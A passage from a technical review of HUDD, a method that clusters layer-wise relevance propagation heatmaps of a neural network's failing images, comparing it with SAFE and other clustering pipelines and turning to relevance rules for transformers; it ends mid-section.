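Suppose three images have a single relevance score each, 0, 1 and 5. Merging the first two would give an SSE of 1²/2 = 0.5, compared with 4²/2 = 8 for the second and third, and 5²/2 = 12.5 for the first and third. The program therefore merges the first two. Adding the third image to this cluster would raise the SSE to (1 + 25 + 16)/3 = 14, so a user who wants compact clusters would stop before adding it.

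Fahmy and colleagues preferred hierarchical clustering to K-means, a popular alternative that repeatedly assigns images to the nearest cluster centre and then recalculates the centres. They argue that calculating centres for such large matrices takes a lot of computation, which is true only if the number of clusters is unknown. For 16 clusters, one round of K-means on the gaze failures needs about 86,000 distances, far fewer than the 14.4 million needed for hierarchical clustering. Trying every number of clusters from 2 to 50 takes 6.8 million distances with one round for each number, and K-means usually needs many rounds. Hierarchical clustering can use the same table of distances for every number of clusters.

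They also decided against DBSCAN, which finds densely packed regions, because they expected some clusters to be much denser than others. They tested neither alternative, explaining that the experiments had already taken 638 hours.

The sequence of mergers does not determine how many clusters to keep. The original version of HUDD used the silhouette coefficient,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is an image's average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 8, s is 0.75, and a value near 1 means that the image clearly belongs where it is. HUDD chose the number of clusters with the best average.

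The released tool uses the Kneedle algorithm instead, as Fahmy and colleagues explain. Kneedle searches for the bend in a curve, after which adding more clusters brings little benefit. If the spread within clusters falls from 100 to 60, 25, 22 and 20 as the number of clusters rises from one to five, the bend is at three clusters.

The choice of settings can change the number of clusters considerably. The failures of a network that detects closed eyes formed three clusters in the original version and 14 in the revised version, although the test set size and the network's accuracy were the same. Fahmy and colleagues changed more than one part of the method between the versions, so the difference may not come from Kneedle alone. Either way, a supplier cannot treat the number of clusters as the number of causes of failure.

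### Choosing a layer

The program carries out this clustering for every layer and then keeps the clusters from one of them. To choose the layer, it calculates the intra-cluster distance (ICD) of each cluster, which is the average distance between the images in it. It then combines these into a weighted figure for the layer:

WICD(L) = (1/K) · Σ_j (|C_j| / N) · ICD(C_j),

where K is the number of clusters in layer L, |C_j| is the number of images in cluster j, and N is the total number of images. HUDD selects the layer with the lowest WICD. The weights ensure that one large, loose cluster counts heavily against a layer, since such a cluster probably mixes several causes.

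These figures are not comparable between layers of different sizes, because Euclidean distance grows with the number of neurons. If every neuron differs by the same amount d, the distance in a layer of n neurons is d · √n. With d = 0.05, the distance is 3.2 in AlexNet's larger dense layers, which have 4,096 neurons (√4,096 = 64), and 10.4 in the convolutional layer with 43,264 relevance scores (√43,264 = 208). HUDD would then select the dense layer, although its images are no more alike.

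Without scaling, larger layers can have the advantage instead. LRP distributes the same total relevance in each layer, so the average neuron in a larger layer receives less. Suppose the output score is 10, and a typical neuron's relevance differs between two images by as much as the layer's average relevance. The distance in a layer of n neurons is then 10/√n, which is 0.16 in the dense layer and 0.05 in the convolutional one. Min-max scaling therefore doesn't make layers of different sizes comparable, and may only replace a preference for large layers with a preference for small ones. Real layers also differ in how unevenly they distribute relevance, so the bias could be larger or smaller than in these examples.

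The factor 1/K introduces another bias. The weights |C_j|/N already add up to 1, so the sum is an average before HUDD divides it by K. If two layers both have an average distance of 10, but one has 5 clusters and the other has 20, the first gets a WICD of 2 and the second gets 0.5.

Both biases affect only which layer HUDD selects. They do not change the clusters within a layer, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A simple correction would be to divide every distance by the average distance between all failing images in that layer and leave out the factor 1/K. HUDD could also use the silhouette coefficient, which is a ratio and so does not depend on the scale of the distances.

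Fahmy and colleagues checked the selection on two networks in the original version. They measured how much the clusters in each layer reduced the variance of simulator settings such as the head angle, using the setting whose variance fell most in each cluster. In both networks, HUDD selected layer 9, which had the largest average reduction. For the network that detects closed eyes, the averages ranged only from 0.33 to 0.48 across all layers, so choosing a different layer would not have done serious harm. These two results are encouraging, but they do not show that the formula will select a good layer in networks with other layer sizes.

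### From clusters to causes

HUDD groups the images, but an engineer has to find the cause of each cluster by looking at some of its images and identifying what they have in common, such as a closed eye. Fahmy and colleagues assume that five images per cluster are enough, which makes 80 images for the gaze network's 16 clusters. HUDD also produces an animation of each cluster. At the 100 images per minute that Fahmy and colleagues use, an engineer could watch all 5,371 failures in less than an hour.

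The fix depends on the cause of the error. If the gaze angle is close to the boundary between two classes, more training images may help, or the engineer may add a camera with a different view. If the eye is looking straight ahead and the network has no class for that direction, retraining on the existing classes cannot solve the problem. Fahmy and colleagues say engineers must then change the network itself, for instance by adding an output class.

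HUDD clusters only failing images, so a feature shared within a cluster may not be the cause of the failures. For example, if a third of the failing images show bright light, they may form a clear cluster, but if a third of the correctly classified images are just as bright, the light probably isn't the cause. An engineer can check this by comparing how often the feature appears in each group.

### Selecting new images and retraining

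HUDD also uses the clusters to choose images for retraining. Engineers first collect a large improvement set, which does not yet need labels. For the gaze network, the set had 72,500 new images from the simulator. HUDD computes a heatmap for each image at the selected layer and selects those close to an existing cluster, on the assumption that the network will fail on them for the same reason.

In the original version, HUDD assigns a new image to the cluster where it would increase the total SSE least, but keeps the image only if adding it does not raise the cluster's average distance. Suppose the three images in a cluster are 4 apart on average. HUDD would accept a new image that is 3 from them on average, because the cluster's average would fall to 3.5. It would reject one that is 6 from them, because the average would rise to 5. This rule excludes many harmless images that were assigned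 to a cluster only because no other was closer, but it also excludes unusual failures, which may be the ones that the training set lacks.

The original version left the number of images per cluster to the user. The revised version calculates the total from the size and accuracy of the test:

number selected = test images × 0.3 × (1 − accuracy).

For the gaze network, with an error rate of 4.05 per cent, this is 132,630 × 0.3 × 0.0405, or about 1,611 images. The number of test images times the error rate is the number of failures, so the number of new images selected is always 30 per cent of the number of failing ones. The figures that Fahmy and colleagues report for all six networks closely match the formula.

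| What the network detects | Failing test images | 30 per cent of these | Clusters | New images selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 1,611 | 16 | 1,615 |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 152 | 14 | 160 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 474 | 17 | 481 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 466 | 71 | 502 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 251 | 14 | 258 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 695 | 20 | 704 |

The actual number is always slightly higher, and the excess is largest for the network with 71 clusters. This would happen if HUDD divides the total among the clusters and rounds each share up. The rule keeps the labelling work small, but it makes the amount of new data depend on the size of the test set. If IEE had tested the same gaze network on ten times as many images, HUDD would have selected about ten times as many for retraining.

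Engineers then label the selected images, and HUDD duplicates images at random until every cluster is equally large. The 1,615 gaze images became 4,192, or 262 for each of the 16 clusters. A rare cause therefore gets as much weight in retraining as a common one, which suits a safety analysis. But a small cluster can end up with many copies of a few images. If a cluster started with only ten images, each would appear about 26 times.

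Finally, HUDD adds these images to the original 61,063 training images and continues training from the network's existing weights. Fahmy and colleagues keep the original images so that the network does not get worse in situations it already handles well. Retraining raised accuracy on all six networks, though by only 0.28 percentage points for the gaze network.

### Which LRP rule HUDD uses

Fahmy and colleagues' formula for linear layers is the z-plus rule. They list linear, max-pooling and convolutional layers separately, so "linear" evidently means dense. For the other layers, they refer to the definitions and code of LRP's inventors. Neither the 2022 description of the tool nor its project page, *HUDD*, names the rule for convolutional layers.

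Montavon (2016), one of LRP's inventors, points out in *Tutorial*, a guide he updated in 2019, that a convolution is a special kind of linear layer, so the same rules apply to both. If HUDD follows this principle with its stated formula, it uses the z-plus rule throughout. But in the guide, Montavon applies a composite rule to VGG-16, with the gamma rule in the lower layers, the epsilon rule in the middle and the basic rule at the top. He also treats max-pooling as averaging, whereas Bach and colleagues sent all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. These choices would produce different internal heatmaps and possibly different clusters, so an engineer who wants to reproduce HUDD's results with another LRP library needs to take the rules from HUDD's code.

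Whichever rule applies to the convolutional layers, relevance first passes through AlexNet's three dense layers. In the dense layers, HUDD's stated formula discards negative contributions, which composite rules usually keep there to distinguish the classes.

### What the internal heatmaps probably measure

Sixt and colleagues proved the rank-one result, and Gu and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps on AlexNet were insensitive to class. Neither group examined HUDD, but their results suggest that its internal heatmaps reflect a layer's activations more than the network's final decision.

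Under the z-plus rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends on the layers above. If the relevance from above is nearly the same for every class, this factor is too. The relevance then reflects the pattern of activations, weighted by how strongly each neuron feeds the later layers through positive connections.

An invented example with two hidden neurons shows this effect even one step below the output. The positive weights from these neurons are 1 and 0.5 for the class TopLeft, and 0.8 and 0.6 for TopCenter. Both class scores are 1.

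| Image | Activations | Relevance for TopLeft | Relevance for TopCenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.31 and 0.69 |

Explaining TopCenter instead of TopLeft changes image A's relevance scores by 0.06. Replacing image A with image B, while still explaining TopLeft, changes the scores by 0.46. Clustering these heatmaps by distance would therefore group images mainly by which neurons were active, with little influence from the predicted class. The class would matter more if the weights differed more between classes, but each further layer of the z-plus rule tends to reduce the class's influence.

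This weakens Attaoui and colleagues' claim that heatmaps let HUDD find similarities based on a characteristic that "actually caused the erroneous DNN result". Such internal heatmaps can show that the network represents two images similarly, but they give much less evidence that the images' common feature caused the wrong answer.

The clusters may still be useful. A closed eye activates different neurons from an open one, so pictures of closed eyes should end up together whether the network labelled them BottomLeft or TopCenter. This helps the engineer, because both errors have the same cause. Problems are more likely when images look alike but are misclassified for different reasons. For example, two drivers might have their heads turned equally far to the left, but one image is misclassified because the gaze angle is near a class boundary and the other because of a reflection in the eye.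 If the reflection activates few neurons, HUDD may put both images in the same cluster, and an engineer who inspects only five images could miss the reflection.

One could test this inference by recomputing the heatmaps for each image's correct class and clustering them again. If the groups hardly changed, the wrong decision would have contributed little to them, and clustering the activations directly might work just as well.

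## 2021 to 2024: what the clusters found, and how they compare with clusters made without LRP

Clusters are useful in a safety analysis if the network fails on all the images in a cluster for the same reason, and if every reason for failure is represented by a cluster. Real photographs rarely come labelled with these reasons, but a simulator records the settings it used for each image, such as the gaze angle and the position of the lamp. Fahmy and colleagues therefore evaluated HUDD's clusters mainly on simulated images, which four of their six networks worked on.

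HUDD produced 14 to 20 clusters for each of five networks and 71 for the facial landmark network. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would see 1.5 per cent of the gaze network's failures and 23 per cent of the landmark network's. The landmark network has so many clusters because HUDD treats seven parts of the face separately. IEE's engineers considered the extra work justified for such a complex task.

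### Similar images within a cluster

The first test measured how much a simulator setting p varies within a cluster C, compared with all the failing images:

reduction = 1 − (variance of p in C) / (variance of p in all failing images).

If the head angle has a variance of 400 among all failures and 40 within a cluster, the reduction is 0.9, so the images in the cluster show heads turned to a similar degree.

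In every cluster, the variance of at least one setting fell, but almost any random group of images would pass this test. Fahmy and colleagues examined 13 settings for the gaze network. If each setting is equally likely to vary more or less in a random group, independently of the others, the chance that none varies less is 1 in 8,192. Larger reductions are better evidence. The variance of at least one setting fell by half or more in every gaze and head-pose cluster, in 96 per cent of the landmark clusters and in 57 per cent of the clusters for the network that detects closed eyes. The gaze clusters contain more than 300 images on average, and a setting's variance would hardly ever fall by half in a random group of that size.

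The clusters are therefore not random, but this does not show that LRP made them coherent. Fahmy and colleagues did not group the same images by any other method, and a program that compared only the images themselves might have produced equally coherent clusters.

### Clusters that match a plausible cause

A setting shared by the images in a cluster may not be the cause of the failures, so Fahmy and colleagues listed values at which they expected a network to fail, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes, a head turned fully to one side, or a pupil hidden by the eyelid. They counted a cluster as explained if it at least halved the variance of one of these settings and its average for that setting was close to a listed value.

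By this standard, 13 of 15 gaze clusters matched a plausible cause, as did 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head pose. Elsewhere, the paper reports 16 gaze clusters. The researchers left the landmark network out of this test because they could not list its likely causes of failure in advance.

The definition of "close" was generous. The boundaries between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average counted as close if it was within 11.25 degrees of a boundary, a quarter of that distance. These zones cover half of all possible angles, so a cluster of images with similar gaze angles would have a 50% chance of counting as close if its average angle were random.

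Fahmy and colleagues inspected the ten unexplained clusters by eye. One gaze cluster showed eyes that were unnaturally wide open, and several clusters for closed eyes showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes or partly covered pupils. In the two remaining head-pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. These two clusters suggested a cause of error that the researchers had not listed in advance. Confirming it would require hiding the teeth in these images and checking whether the network's answers improved.

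### SAFE: describing the images with another network

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) compared LRP-based clusters with clusters made without LRP. It introduced SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which needs only the images a network failed on, not access to the network itself.

SAFE passes each failing image through VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and takes 512 numbers describing the image from a layer near the output. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these to 256 numbers, which give the image's position along the 256 directions in which the images differ most.

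SAFE groups these descriptions using DBSCAN, which finds densely packed regions. Two images are neighbours if their distance is below a threshold, and an image with enough neighbours is a core point. A cluster consists of core points linked as neighbours, together with their other neighbours. For example, if five images have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the threshold is 1.5 and a core point needs two neighbours, then the images at 1 and 2 are core points and form a cluster with those at 0 and 3. DBSCAN labels the image at 10 as noise because it belongs to no cluster.

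DBSCAN can form clusters of any shape, whereas HUDD's method of merging clusters favours compact, round ones. DBSCAN also leaves out images that don't fit any cluster, which keeps the clusters coherent but may hide a rare failure. HUDD assigns every failing image to a cluster.

SAFE did at least as well as HUDD on the three networks for which the researchers had listed likely causes. The last two rows of the table give the share of listed values that at least one cluster matched.

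| Measure | Gaze | Closed eyes | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters, HUDD | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Number of clusters, SAFE | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Clusters with a plausible cause, HUDD | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| Clusters with a plausible cause, SAFE | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| Listed values matched, HUDD | 71% | 50% | 60% |
| Listed values matched, SAFE | 92% | 64% | 80% |

The figures for SAFE are medians over ten trained copies of each network. Attaoui and colleagues ran HUDD only once per network, because computing the distances between heatmaps took too long.

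Attaoui and colleagues attribute SAFE's advantage to features that capture edges, corners and the shape of the eye, and to clusters that can take any shape. But SAFE also produced more clusters than HUDD on all three networks. For closed eyes, its clusters averaged 15 images, compared with 36 for HUDD. Smaller clusters tend to be more uniform, as they acknowledge, and a larger number of clusters can match more of the listed values. SAFE and HUDD differ in their features, clustering algorithm and number of clusters, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of SAFE's advantage comes from replacing LRP.

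On photographs of faces with and without eyeglasses, SAFE usually produced two clusters for about 800 failures, while HUDD produced 14. These are real photographs without recorded settings, so neither number can be checked against known causes. Even so, two clusters would do little to help an engineer separate causes.

SAFE used much less time and storage than HUDD. For the 72,500 new gaze images from which the methods choose retraining data, SAFE took 176 seconds to extract the features, while HUDD took 3,920 seconds to compute the heatmaps. SAFE's features occupied 74 megabytes, or roughly one kilobyte per image, and HUDD's heatmaps occupied about 79 gigabytes, or roughly one megabyte per image.

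### A test with people

HUDD was evaluated on the assumption that an engineer can recognise the cause of a cluster from five images. Attaoui and colleagues tested this assumption with 19 doctoral students in Luxembourg and Ottawa. Each student saw three random sets of 5, 10 and 15 images from clusters that SAFE had made for three different networks. The students ticked what the images had in common on a list of descriptions, such as "The eyes are abnormally open", or chose "None of the above".

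Using more than five images did not clearly help the students. With five images, 17 of the 19 students answered correctly, compared with 16 with ten images and 14 with fifteen. The decline may be due to chance, but a larger set is also more likely to include an image that doesn't belong.

The students could choose the correct description from a list, but an engineer has to think of it, which is harder. The students could identify a feature such as visible teeth only if the list mentioned it. The test also had no comparison group that looked at failing images in random order, so it does not measure how much the clusters helped. All the clusters came from SAFE, so the test supports HUDD only indirectly.

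### What the clusters add to retraining

Both methods also use their clusters to choose new images for retraining. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler strategies in which people label the same number of new images as for HUDD, but chosen at random. One strategy retrains the network only on the images it gets wrong, and the other retrains it on the whole sample. Attaoui and colleagues later added SAFE to the comparison. The table gives each strategy's average accuracy on the test set over ten runs.

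| Network | Before retraining | Better simple strategy | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

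HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but it beat the better simple strategy by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more data. For head pose and facial landmarks, the new images showed two faces the network had not seen in training, and a random sample of them gave about 95 per cent of HUDD's gain. The clusters mattered most for closed eyes, where the simple strategy gave two thirds of HUDD's gain, and for gaze, where random selection made the network slightly worse.

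Even these small leads may be overstated, because HUDD and SAFE choose new images that resemble the failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. The simple strategies did not use those failures. Testing on a fresh set of images would show how much of the advantage remains.

SAFE improved on HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94 points, and the difference was statistically significant on every network except the one for eyeglasses. The largest difference was on facial landmarks, but the comparison there is uneven because SAFE selected 659 images and HUDD 502. On head pose and traffic signs, SAFE did better than HUDD with fewer images.

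Fahmy and colleagues also report that HUDD reached 97 per cent on eyeglasses, while MODE, an earlier debugging method, reached 89 per cent. Neither MODE's code nor its original network was available, so they took its figure from the MODE paper and trained a new network for HUDD. The eight-point difference therefore does not come from a comparison under equal conditions.

### SEDE: turning a cluster into a condition

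With HUDD and SAFE, a person still has to put each cluster's common feature into words. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes SEDE (Simulator-based Explanation for DNN failurEs), which does this automatically if engineers have a suitable simulator.

SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs on which the network fails. These photographs have no simulator settings, so for each cluster a genetic algorithm searches for settings that produce similar images, repeatedly changing and recombining the most promising ones. SEDE collects settings that make the network fail and others that do not. A rule-learning program called PART then looks for conditions on the settings that describe the failures.

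For a cluster of photographs of drivers who look down in poor light, SEDE might produce a rule such as "head tilted down by more than 20 degrees and lamp brightness below 0.3". Such a rule is close to what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. An engineer can estimate how often drivers meet the condition and generate more images that satisfy it, either for retraining or to check the rule. Fahmy's evaluation includes such a check for 26 clusters, 17 for head pose and 9 for facial landmarks. It compares a network's accuracy within the conditions that SEDE identified with its accuracy over all inputs.

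SEDE can express rules only about what the simulator lets the user control. The simulator settings that Fahmy and colleagues examined for the head-pose network describe the camera, the lamp and the position of the head, but not the mouth. SEDE could not have used them to express "visible teeth", but it might have found a rule about settings that happened to accompany the teeth.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* points out that SEDE can also start from clusters made without LRP.

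### Ninety-nine combinations

In the same work, the group behind HUDD and SAFE addressed that question with a much larger comparison. They divided the process into three steps and tried several options for each, so the heatmaps can be replaced without changing the other steps.

The first step described each image by a set of numbers, in one of eleven ways. Two used LRP heatmaps, either the internal heatmap from the layer that HUDD selects or the ordinary heatmap of the pixels. A third used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The other eight used four networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each in its original form and after fine-tuning (further training on the task's images).

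The second step either left these numbers unchanged, reduced them to ten with PCA, or reduced them to two with UMAP. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and arranges the images on a plane so that linked images stay together. The third step grouped the images with K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts its distance threshold to each cluster. Eleven descriptions, three options for reduction and three clustering algorithms make 99 combinations, which the researchers call pipelines.

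The comparison does not include HUDD in its published form. The researchers dropped its hierarchical clustering after a preliminary trial on head pose, in which it separated the clusters much less well than the three algorithms they kept. The comparison therefore tests LRP heatmaps as descriptions of images, not the complete HUDD method.

### Failures with a known cause

The researchers created failures themselves so that they would know the true causes. They altered images that a network had handled correctly until it failed. In some images, they covered part of a face with a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses, or placed an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on a car seat. In others, they changed the whole image by adding noise, blurring it, darkening it, or shrinking it inside a black frame.

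The study used six networks. Three were the familiar ones for gaze, closed eyes and head pose. A fourth detected children left alone in a car, and two predicted the steering angle or the positions of other cars from real road images. The researchers altered the images for each network in four to eight ways, with the same number of images for each kind of alteration. They also included an equally large group of ordinary failures, because an engineer would encounter both.

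The researchers judged the clusters by purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common known cause. Coverage is the share of known causes that at least one cluster captures. A cluster counted as capturing a cause if at least 90 per cent of its images had that cause. For example, a cluster of 20 images captures blurring if 18 of them are blurred (90 per cent purity), but captures no cause if only 17 are (85 per cent). The researchers ignored clusters that contained no altered images.

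The table shows the results for pipelines that use UMAP and DBSCAN, averaged over the six networks.

| Description of the images | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal LRP heatmap | 63% | 77% |
| LRP heatmap of the pixels | 60% | 65% |
| Autoencoder | 63% | 55% |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 93% |
| Inception-V3 | 91% | 100% |
| Xception | 89% | 90% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | 40% | 17% |

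Pretrained networks did much better than LRP heatmaps when the other two steps were the same. The earlier comparison of SAFE and HUDD could not show this. Fine-tuning the networks on images without the alterations removed the advantage. The researchers suspect that it made the networks lose general features that would have revealed noise or strange objects.

The choice of clustering algorithm also mattered. With UMAP and K-means, HUDD's internal heatmaps captured 4 per cent of the causes, but with UMAP and DBSCAN they captured 77 per cent. No other combination with internal heatmaps exceeded 38 per cent. Some apparent shortcomings of LRP may therefore come from the clustering method.

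Clustering heatmaps of a hidden layer instead of heatmaps of the pixels raised the average purity over all nine combinations only from 52 to 53 per cent. The change made more difference for the rulers in Pahde and colleagues' melanoma images. A ruler can lie anywhere in a photograph, whereas most of the alterations here affect every pixel, so ignoring position helps less.

### Why heatmaps did badly on these failures

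The researchers suggest that heatmaps are unsuited to causes of failure that affect the whole image. If one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has one over the eyes, the network may respond to different parts of each face. The two heatmaps will then differ, even though blur caused both failures.

This matters for the overall result because most of the test cases are whole-image changes. All six networks received the four whole-image alterations, which makes 24 cases. Only five cases had local causes, four for head pose and one for car seats. Heatmaps might have done better in a test with more local causes, such as hands, glasses and misplaced objects.

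But it would probably not have reversed the ranking. For head pose, four of the eight causes were objects that covered part of the face. No heatmap pipeline there produced clusters more than 72 per cent pure, whereas VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN reached 99.6 per cent.

The test also favours pretrained networks because every altered image is a failure by design and the alteration is usually its most noticeable feature. A program can therefore do well by sorting the images by appearance, without any information about the network that failed. In ordinary failures, the most visible similarity may have nothing to do with the error. Pictures of the same person could form a very uniform cluster even if the network failed on some because of the gaze angle and on others because of a reflection.

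### Rare causes

In the tests so far, every cause was equally common. To study rare causes, the researchers assembled ten new sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images for each cause, and tried the eight best pipelines on them. All eight used pretrained networks without fine-tuning. A cause counted as rare if it made up less than 18 per cent of the images in a set.

The pipeline that combined VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN captured every common cause and 85 per cent of the rare ones. The three pipelines that used K-means captured only 34 to 51 per cent of the rare causes, because K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size and split a small group among larger neighbouring clusters. None of the eight pipelines worked well for causes that accounted for fewer than 5 per cent of the failures.

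On average across the sets for gaze, closed eyes and head pose, internal heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN captured 68 per cent of the causes, compared with 93 per cent for VGG-16. Clustering can help an engineer notice an uncommon failure, as was hoped of HUDD, but any of these methods may miss a very rare one.

### Failures that nobody injected

LRP did better on the networks' own errors. For gaze, closed eyes and head pose, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* compares the pipelines on unaltered images that the networks got wrong and whose simulator settings are close to a listed problem value. These included 4,937 images for gaze, 283 for closed eyes and 865 for head pose.

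HUDD's internal heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, at 92 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for VGG-16 with the same two steps. VGG-16 had higher coverage, capturing every listed cause, while HUDD's heatmaps captured 91 per cent of them.

The heatmaps probably did better because of the kind of failure involved. Most of the listed causes for gaze and head pose are angles near the boundary between two classes. The network under test has learned to represent these angles, and the internal heatmaps are based on its neurons. VGG-16 learned to recognise objects and animals, for which a difference of a few degrees in gaze does not matter.

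The coverage figures are not comparable with those for injected causes, because the researchers used a looser criterion here. They counted a cluster as capturing the most common cause among its images, even if that cause accounted for well under 90 per cent of them. The causes could also overlap, since one image may show both a half-closed eye and a gaze near a boundary. The five-point difference in purity comes from only three networks.

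For a safety analysis, the researchers prefer VGG-16 because finding every cause matters more than slightly purer clusters. This is sensible if an engineer can use only one method. An engineer with access to the network could run both and inspect the clusters that differ, since the two methods seem to suit different kinds of failure.

### Figures that do not agree

The study's numbers conflict in two places, and both conflicts affect the verdict on LRP. The main text gives the median purity for injected causes as 80 per cent for pretrained networks without fine-tuning and 65 per cent for heatmaps and autoencoders. The appendix lists the purity of every pipeline. Its 36 figures for pretrained networks have a median of 81 per cent, which agrees with the text, but its 27 figures for heatmaps and autoencoders have a median of only 52 per cent and a maximum of 65. If the appendix is right, the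 gap is 29 percentage points rather than the 15 in the main text.

The other conflict points in the opposite direction. In the comparison of injected and ordinary failures, HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN reach 99 per cent purity and 96 per cent coverage on injected causes for gaze, closed eyes and head pose. The appendix gives the following figures for the same pipeline and networks.

| Network | Purity | Coverage |
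|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 70% | 100% |
| Closed eyes | 59% | 50% |
| Head pose | 68% | 75% |
| Average | 66% | 75% |

These results cannot come from the same run. The pipeline that combines pixel heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN shows a similar discrepancy, with a purity of 99 per cent in one source and an average of 66 per cent in the other. For VGG-16, the two figures are close, at 100 and 97 per cent.

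If the higher figures are correct, heatmaps worked almost as well as pretrained networks on these three networks, and the main conclusion is too harsh on LRP. The appendix is more detailed, and its averages follow from the figures for each network, so it is the more reliable source on the injected causes. It has no figures for ordinary failures, so HUDD's 92 per cent appears only in the comparison whose other HUDD figures conflict with the appendix. Somebody should recompute it from the published data before relying on it.

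### The price of pure clusters

High purity is easier to achieve with many small clusters. A cluster of two images, for example, is at least 50 per cent pure if either has a known cause. The recommended pipeline, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, produced 174 clusters for the 28 injected causes it captured, or about six per cause. For head pose alone, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes. VGG-16 with K-means and no dimensionality reduction produced 19 clusters that were almost as pure, at 93 per cent, but it captured 17 of the 29 causes.

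The researchers estimate that their recommended pipeline saves an engineer 91 per cent of the work of inspecting every image. This assumes that a cluster takes no longer to inspect than a single image, because the engineer watches an animation of it. An engineer who instead inspects five images from each of the 174 clusters looks at up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving falls to about 56 per cent. Because there are several clusters per cause, someone also has to recognise which ones belong together. Otherwise the same triggering condition could appear in the safety analysis several times.

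### The missing comparison

None of the 99 pipelines used the activations of the network under test, so it is unclear whether relevance contributed anything to HUDD's good result on ordinary failures, or whether the activations alone would have produced equally pure clusters. A fair test would cluster the activations and the heatmaps of the same layer, using UMAP and DBSCAN for both.

Researchers have continued to cluster relevance scores despite the strong results for pretrained networks. Fahmy's thesis adds an extended version of HUDD to the comparison of pipelines. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues still used LRP relevance to search medical data for misleading cues. They wanted to find out what a network relies on when it predicts a class, including when it is right. Another network's description of the images cannot show that.

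## 2022 to 2026: relevance propagation in transformers and language models

The networks HUDD analyzes multiply activations by weights that are the same for every image, and LRP's original rules rely on those weights. Transformers, which underlie current language models and many image models, also multiply activations by other activations. LRP needed new rules for these multiplications before anyone could use it to study how language models fail.

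### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An image transformer does the same with square patches of a picture. These numbers pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small dense network, usually called the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing numbers, a running total known as the residual stream. After the last block, a language model uses the last token's numbers to calculate a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

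For the attention step, the model calculates a query, a key and a value from each token. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by the keys of the tokens it can draw on, which gives a match score q_i for each of them. Softmax converts the match scores into attention weights p_i that add up to 1, just as it converts class scores into probabilities. The result is the sum of the values, weighted by attention:

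y = Σ_i p_i v_i.

Layer normalisation keeps a token's numbers on a standard scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε).

Attention weights multiply their inputs as the weights in an ordinary layer do, but the model recalculates them for every text. It also recalculates the standard deviation used in layer normalization.

### Why the basic rule goes wrong

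Suppose a network multiplies two activations, 2 and 3. Gradient times input, which matches the basic rule in ReLU networks, assigns the whole product, 6, to each factor, so the total relevance is 12 instead of 6.

In attention, the error varies from case to case. Suppose two tokens have values of 3 and 2 and match scores of 1.386 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Gradient times input assigns 2.4 and 0.4 to the two values, which already add up to the whole output, and then assigns another 0.22 to the first match score. Because a match score is the product of a query and a key, going one step further back assigns 0.22 to each of them, so it is counted twice.

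Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the size of this error depends on the covariance between match scores and values. The total is too large when the tokens that receive more attention also push the output up more, and too small when they push it up less.

Layer normalisation has the opposite effect, because it makes relevance disappear. Doubling all of a token's numbers leaves the normalised numbers practically unchanged, so the derivatives cancel out. For the inputs 1, 2 and 6, the third output is 1.39, but gradient times input assigns relevances of 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07, which add up to zero. Ali and colleagues' equation for the general case is

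Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − variance / (variance + ε)) · Σ_i R(y_i).

Since ε is tiny, almost no relevance passes through. In one transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of the relevance scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to explain.

### Treating the computed factors as constants

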